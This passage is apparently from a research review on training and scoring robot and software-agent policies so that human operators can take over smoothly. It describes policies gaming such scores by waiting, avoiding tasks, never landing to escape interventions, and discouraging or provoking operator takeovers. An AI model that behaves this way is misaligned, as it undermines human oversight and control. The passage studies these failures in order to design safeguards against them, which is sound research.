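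A minimum requirement is safer than a weight for anything the designer will not trade away. For example, training could maximise success after takeover among policies that succeed alone at least 90% of the time, which would select B. If the minimum were 94%, only A would qualify, however well B did after takeovers.

### What it costs to change who is in control

The basic score accounts for a switch only by its effect on the result. Some recent models also include the effort of switching. These models keep the policy fixed and calculate when control should switch, but they require many of the same measurements as a takeover score.

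Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, treat the person and the machine as a team with one shared cost to minimise. Let Δ be the future cost that human control would save, *h* the person's switching cost, *a* the machine's switching cost, and *q* the probability that the person gets control when overriding alone. While the machine is in control, the team has three sensible options:

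| Option | Expected saving | Δ = 0.4 | Δ = 0.6 | Δ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the machine in control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Person overrides alone | *q*Δ − *h* | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Both agree to switch | Δ − *h* − *a* | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The figures assume that *h* = 0.3, *a* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.7. The machine should keep control when Δ is 0.4, the person should override when it is 0.6, and both should agree to switch when it is 1.0. Overriding alone can be the best option only if *q* is at least *h*/(*h* + *a*), which is 0.6 here.

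The researchers' two papers describe *q* differently. The first describes it as how likely the person is to override. *Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) defines it as the chance that an attempted override succeeds, which fits the formula better. Its proof never compares an agreed switch with leaving the machine in control, so the published rule can miss the best option when *q* is low.

The researchers tested their rule on a simulated drone descending to a target height, with a simulated pilot. The average total cost was 40.5, compared with 43.2 when the pilot flew throughout and 45.6 when the autopilot did. These are reductions of 6% and 11%, although the paper's conclusion gives 35% and 47%. A simpler rule, which called the pilot whenever the drone was too far off target, did worst at 55.3. In this model, the switching cost rises with the square of the drone's error, so it is already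 high when the simpler rule calls the pilot. Real takeovers may have the same problem if people find it harder to take over in a bad state.

Errors by software agents can also lead to further errors. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that failed to read a file because it used the wrong path, then wrongly reported that a setup step was missing. In the paper's model, each error temporarily raises the rate of new ones. Suppose the normal rate is one error an hour, and each error initially adds two an hour, an increase that halves every ten minutes. Twenty minutes after a single error, the rate is still 1.5 an hour.

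In recorded coding sessions, knowing about past errors improved predictions of later ones, but the test data contained only 52 errors. Yan and colleagues then simulated a project in which a supervisor chooses when to take control and how carefully to check the work. Constant human control gave the best final quality at the highest operating cost, while leaving the agent alone gave the worst quality at the lowest cost. The learned rule fell between the two on both measures.

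Takeover experiments could supply the costs these models need:

| Quantity | Possible measurement | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of human control | State gap, using a warm operator | A cold operator's result already includes the entry cost |
| Person's switching cost | Entry cost from the same saved state, plus reported effort | Takeover time alone leaves out mistakes made while settling in |
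| Machine's switching cost | Delays and errors just after hand-back | Leftover plans can inflate it |
| Chance that an override works | Share of attempted overrides that take effect in time | The intervention rate also depends on how often help was needed |

The score also has to express outcomes and the burden of switching control in the same units. A designer must decide, for example, how many seconds of operator effort are worth one extra success per hundred attempts.

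### Can a simulated operator replace a person?

Human trials are too slow for most training. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 75% to 80% in the success rate after takeover, researchers would need about 1,100 takeovers for each policy. At one minute per takeover, testing each version would take about 18 hours, and training may produce hundreds of versions. Designers will therefore need simulated operators for most of the training.

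The most encouraging evidence from robotics comes from the experiment described earlier. A simulated operator that stepped in when progress stalled ranked six training methods in the same order as four people did. To make this operator imperfect, as people are, Teegavarapu and colleagues used a half-trained policy that succeeded about 50% to 70% of the time.

The simulated operator's skill affected which training methods looked good. With perfect corrections, methods that copied the operator were competitive, but they fell behind as the corrections got worse. A simulated operator that is too skilled could also make a takeover score misleading, by recovering from states where a person would fail. The matching order shows that the simulation was useful for comparing training methods, but not that it can predict how well a person will recover from a particular state.

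In a study with ten people, Korkmaz and Bıyık's model predicted when people would intervene better than a neural network trained on earlier interventions did. But the model considers only the current state and assumes that people know how the robot tends to behave. An operator who takes over without preparation may not know this, which is part of what makes taking over difficult.

One simulated operator also cannot represent all human operators. In *I3L*, three people with different levels of experience supervised a robot as it learned to hang up mugs. In the first round, they controlled it for 16.1%, 34.6% and 16.4% of the time. After three rounds, their cumulative shares were 11.8%, 19.9% and 14.7%. Each person's corrections trained a separate policy, so the later differences reflect both the operators and the policies.

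There is more evidence about simulated users of chatbots and software agents. These users send messages instead of taking control, but researchers also have to ask whether success with a simulation carries over to people.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users, then asked 283 people to compare the assistants. One simulated user was a language model instructed to act like a person. The assistant trained with it earned higher rewards from that simulated user, but people preferred this assistant to the untrained one only 50.6% of the time, about the same as chance. Another simulated user had learned from real people's messages, and people preferred the assistant trained with it 58.1% of the time. Using a larger model as the simulated user helped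 only when that model had learned from real messages.

Simulated users can also make an agent look better than it is. Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people and 31 language models play customers in the same 165 tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, who tended to give every detail at once and complain less. A simulated robot operator with perfect knowledge of the scene would similarly make takeovers look too easy, because it would not need time to understand what had happened.

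A fixed correction would not solve this. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the user. Tests with simulated users also underestimated the agent's performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

Variety during training seems to help. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), one agent trained with a simulated user whose replies hardly varied. Its training reward rose faster and higher than that of an agent trained with more varied replies, but its real ability got worse. Making every simulated user less capable is not enough. In one test in *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), the performance of agents trained with weak users dropped less when a strong user became weak, but only because they had done worse with the strong user. A takeover score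 that rewarded a small entry cost could mislead in the same way.

The best remedy is to base simulated operators on recordings of people and keep some of those operators out of training. Suh and colleagues found that testing assistants with unfamiliar simulated users revealed the same weakness as testing them with people. The chess agents of Hamade and colleagues also lost much of their advantage with unfamiliar partners. In *MIMESIS* (2026), agents trained with a simulator based on human conversations did better with all nine unfamiliar simulated users than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. But all nine were language models, so they may share some unrealistic habits.

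Some testing with people is still necessary. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing many agents in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. If the people rank the agents differently, the simulation is not good enough to choose between them.

### Scoring well without making takeovers easier

Even with a perfect simulated operator, the policy could raise its score in other ways, most simply by waiting. Suppose an operator who starts the task from the beginning succeeds 95% of the time. Policy B could stand still for the first half of each episode, do the task in the second half and still succeed 92% of the time alone. If the handover came while B was waiting, the operator would succeed 95% of the time instead of 75%. Waiting would therefore raise the average success rate after takeover to 85%, and B's score at *p* = 0.2 from 0.886 to 0.906.

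Choosing handover points by progress instead of elapsed time would prevent this. The software could stop the policy when the cup has travelled a quarter, half or three quarters of the way, and count an episode as a failure if the cup never gets that far. The score should also penalize total time, so that moving slowly is not rewarded.

A high value of *p* favors inaction even more. At *p* = 0.9, a policy that never moved would score 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, compared with 0.767 for the original version of B. Requiring a minimum level of solo performance rules out such a policy.

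In a related setting, policies have learned to avoid the task. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, describe a simulated lunar lander whose supervisor stepped in if it descended too fast near the ground. RLIF, a training method that penalises interventions, produced a lander that stayed away from the ground and never landed. This happened because the supervisor stopped only one kind of mistake, which many useless policies can avoid. If the supervisor had stopped every action that differed from the best one, only the best policy could have avoided interventions.

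The researchers' remedy keeps the new policy close to an earlier one that already does part of the task:

$$\text{reward} = -\,\text{intervention} - \omega\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $\pi$ is the new policy, $\pi_0$ is the earlier one, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much their action choices differ, and ω sets how much that difference counts. With this reward, the lander landed successfully. A takeover score could include the same penalty, but the penalty would also preserve flaws in the earlier policy, such as moving too slowly.

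A policy that can choose its tasks or states might also avoid the hard ones, for example by clearing only the light cups from a table. Fixing the tasks and starting positions limits this. Evaluators should count unattempted tasks as failures and report results separately for each difficulty level.

### When the policy can influence the takeover

If operators choose when to take over, rewarding the outcome also rewards the policy for influencing that choice. Policy A's chance of success falls by 55 percentage points when an operator takes over, so training would favour behaviour that discourages takeovers, such as moving smoothly while the cup slips. Policy B's chance falls by only 17 points, so training would favour such behaviour less strongly.

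The policy can also gain by provoking a takeover. If it would succeed 50% of the time from some state and an operator would succeed 80% of the time, it might wobble the cup to make the operator step in. Whether the policy learns to avoid takeovers or to provoke them, it loses the indifference to interruption that Orseau and Armstrong wanted to protect.

Teegavarapu and colleagues encountered a version of this problem when they gave their robot a bonus for actions taken during human interventions, so that it would explore the movements people had shown it. Reinforcement learning also passes rewards back to earlier actions. With a bonus of 0.5 and a weight of 0.9 on future reward, the action just before the takeover gains 0.45, even if it was the mistake that made the person step in. In a small grid world, the bonus spread to every state the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck before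 reaching its goal.

They fixed this by keeping two estimates of value. One includes the bonus and guides the policy, while the other ignores the bonus and supplies all estimates of future reward. The bonus therefore applies only to the intervention. A takeover score can't use this fix directly, because it has to reward the earlier actions that left the operator in a good position. It also has to avoid rewarding the policy for causing or preventing the takeover.

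Random handover largely prevents the policy from influencing whether a takeover happens, provided that the policy can't see or change the handover point. In a simulator, the policy can finish the task undisturbed, and an operator can then complete it from saved states at several stages of progress. The policy's behaviour then has no effect on whether a takeover happens. Designers should use takeovers that operators start themselves only for evaluation, not in the reward.

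This removes the incentive from training, but it doesn't guarantee that the policy will be indifferent when real operators choose when to take over. Researchers could check by telling the policy in some test runs that an operator is watching and ready to step in, and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

A more cautious option is to use the score only for evaluation. Engineers would train policies as usual and then compare them on takeovers, so no policy would learn to exploit the score. But when they choose the best of many versions, its score may be partly luck. If 100 versions all had a true success rate of 75% after takeover and each had 50 test takeovers, the best would probably score nearly 90%. The chosen version therefore needs a second test with new operators and new handover points.
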